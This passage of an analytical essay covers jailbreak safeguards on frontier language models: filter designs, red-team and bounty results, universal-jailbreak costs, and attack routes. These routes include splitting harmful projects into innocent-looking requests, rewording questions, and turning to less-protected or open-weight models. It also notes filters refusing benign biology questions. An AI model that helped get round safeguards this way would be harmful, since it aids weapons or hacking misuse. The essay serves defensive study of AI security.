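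That is a large drawback compared with the earlier filters, even though a weaker answer is better than a refusal. Most requests about biology, including legitimate ones, went to the weaker model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch when a writer asked Fable 5. The question stopped triggering it soon afterwards.

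One outside tester sent Fable 5 single messages asking for harmful help with hacking, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of work in a bounty program produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four kinds of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that only disguised the text almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

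The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June was much narrower. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers found it and that the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could match its most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

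This case shows that a company can use a reported jailbreak to improve its safeguards within about two weeks, but it is a poor example of prevented harm.

OpenAI also uses two stages to protect against biological misuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a filter that uses little compute first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and only if it is does a second filter, which uses more compute, check it for danger. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic.

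### How long does it take to find a universal jailbreak?

The clearest evidence of progress comes from AISI, which compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known way to make the earlier system answer dangerous biological questions. Getting the later system to answer them took more than seven hours and required a new method.

By December 2025, AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that safeguards had improved much less outside biology and varied enormously between companies. More capable models were not reliably safer. The variation seemed to depend mainly on how much effort and money each company had put into its safeguards.

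In spring 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against hacking, The Decoder reports. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test, even when the model was acting as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version.

| Test | Danger | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
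| AISI, first system in comparison | Biological | 10 minutes | Yes |
| AISI, second system in comparison | Biological | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | Chemical | About 3,700 hours in total | Yes, one |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Weapons of several kinds | 1,736 hours in total | No |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5, 2026 | Hacking | Over 1,000 hours in total | No |

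Readers can't use the table to rank these systems, because the questions and standards of success differed. The bounty totals also combine the hours of many people, who may have tried the same unsuccessful ideas. But experienced specialists can evidently find jailbreaks in hours that a crowd may miss in hundreds of hours. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore only moderate evidence that a safeguard is strong.

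Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure. The automated method that UK AISI introduced in February 2026 works even against the best-defended systems. An attacker who obtains such software may need computing power more than skill.

FAR.AI estimated the cost in money instead. It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, and calculated how much someone using it would spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In results from July 2026, it found no such method for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and one that worked for hacking alone cost $24.

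These prices apply to an attacker who relies on FAR.AI's toolkit without much skill. Experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some of the models. FAR.AI had also tested earlier versions of Anthropic's safeguards, for which Cunningham and colleagues thank it. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to attribute to the method alone.

### Ways around the safeguards

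If Fable 5 refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try Grok. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole field therefore depends heavily on the least protected advanced models. On this view, Anthropic's filters protect the public only to the extent that Claude can do dangerous things that less protected models can't.

Open-weight models make the problem worse. Van hamme argues that criminals take the easiest route, and that downloading a model with its refusals already removed is easier than repeatedly looking for new jailbreaks. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters. AISI adds that a developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

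Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

A delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know that a dangerous ability exists but most criminals can't easily use it. Software companies could use those months to find and fix their vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's restricted programme was meant to help them do. The benefit is less clear for biological weapons, since laboratories and governments may need years to prepare.

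Developers could instead remove dangerous material from a model's training data, so an attacker has less harmful knowledge to extract. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

Attackers can also divide a harmful project into requests that look harmless, as the spies did with Claude Code. Anthropic's tests only partly measure this danger because they start from questions that are clearly about weapons. Some testers tried splitting up the questions, and one of the most successful tactics was to reword a question until it sounded innocent. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many of the resulting answers earned points from the grader without being very useful. Someone who collected dozens of these answers over several weeks could perhaps combine them into something useful, even if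 no single answer helped much.

A filter that examines one conversation at a time can't do much about attacks spread over many requests. Partly to detect such attacks, Anthropic now keeps all Fable 5 users' records for 30 days, including those of business customers. Customers lose some privacy as a result, and the records still won't reveal an attacker who uses several companies' models.

Restricting who can use a model may prevent more misuse than filtering what it writes. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some protections removed, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations it trusts. Account checks can also make it harder for someone caught misusing a model to return under another name.

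But restricted access works only while competitors restrict similar models. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was already generally available when AISI found it comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Restrictions also deny a model's benefits to everyone who doesn't qualify for access. Better filters let Anthropic offer most of Mythos's abilities to the public, so one benefit of jailbreak research is wider access to useful models.

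### Is it enough to stop 99% of users?

In *Is 99% Enough?*, the security researcher shavidan123 argues that developers should aim to make jailbreaks too difficult for 99% of users and focus on detecting and responding to the remaining attacks. The researcher reasons that perfect protection is impossible and that most people don't know how to use methods such as GCG. In this view, research on stronger attacks would still be worthwhile, but mainly for understanding how models work.

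This is a sensible goal for many common harms. If a safeguard stops 99% of the people who would use a chatbot to harass someone, it prevents most of that harassment, even if a few skilled users get through. Creo and colleagues' findings also suggest that ordinary users rarely attempt anything complicated.

The argument is weaker for catastrophic harm, because the 1% who get through may include the most dangerous people. Suppose 1,000 users want to attack a water system, and only 20 of them have the skill to do it with a model's help. If those 20 are also the most able to get past the safeguards, stopping the other 980 prevents very little harm. A state-sponsored group can hire experts, so it may be much more capable than a typical user.

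The 99% could also shrink quickly. Users can copy an attack without understanding it, and some of the techniques that worked in FAR.AI's tests came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. Creo and colleagues warn that academics could upset the balance by publishing attacks more sophisticated than ordinary users would devise. Fast repairs reduce this danger for commercial models but not for open-weight ones.

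A safeguard that only delays skilled attackers can still help, because a company has a better chance of noticing an attacker who needs seven hours than one who needs ten minutes. This is why Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the company's aim as making universal jailbreaks very hard to develop and catching those that succeed, rather than preventing every jailbreak.

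### Who deserves the credit?

Published research clearly contributed to Anthropic's filters. Sharma and colleagues used known jailbreak styles to create training examples, and built some of their test attacks from techniques described in earlier papers, including those on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They found that the filters generally became more accurate when trained on a wider range of variations. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the value of known attacks, but the variations included translations and paraphrases, which people could have thought of without jailbreak papers.

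The probe in the 2026 version draws more on interpretability than on jailbreak research. Anthropic redesigned the filters because of weaknesses found through its own testing programme, which paid outsiders to attack a system that most academics could not have studied in the same depth. Cunningham and colleagues also thank British and American government testers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its protections against hacking.

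No experiment separates the contributions of academics from those of companies and government testers. Most likely, academics supplied many of the early ideas, attacks and tests, while companies and government testers did most of the later work of making the safeguards withstand attacks.

Another variation on GCG would probably have little practical importance under the criteria for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic has proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. These criteria measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. A method that makes a small open-weight model answer AdvBench requests adds almost no dangerous ability, no matter how high its attack success rate is.

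More such papers would not have helped the weakest commercial models much either. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests was of a known type that other companies were already defending against. The developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have learned about those defences from existing work, so the main problem was that they had not invested enough in using them.
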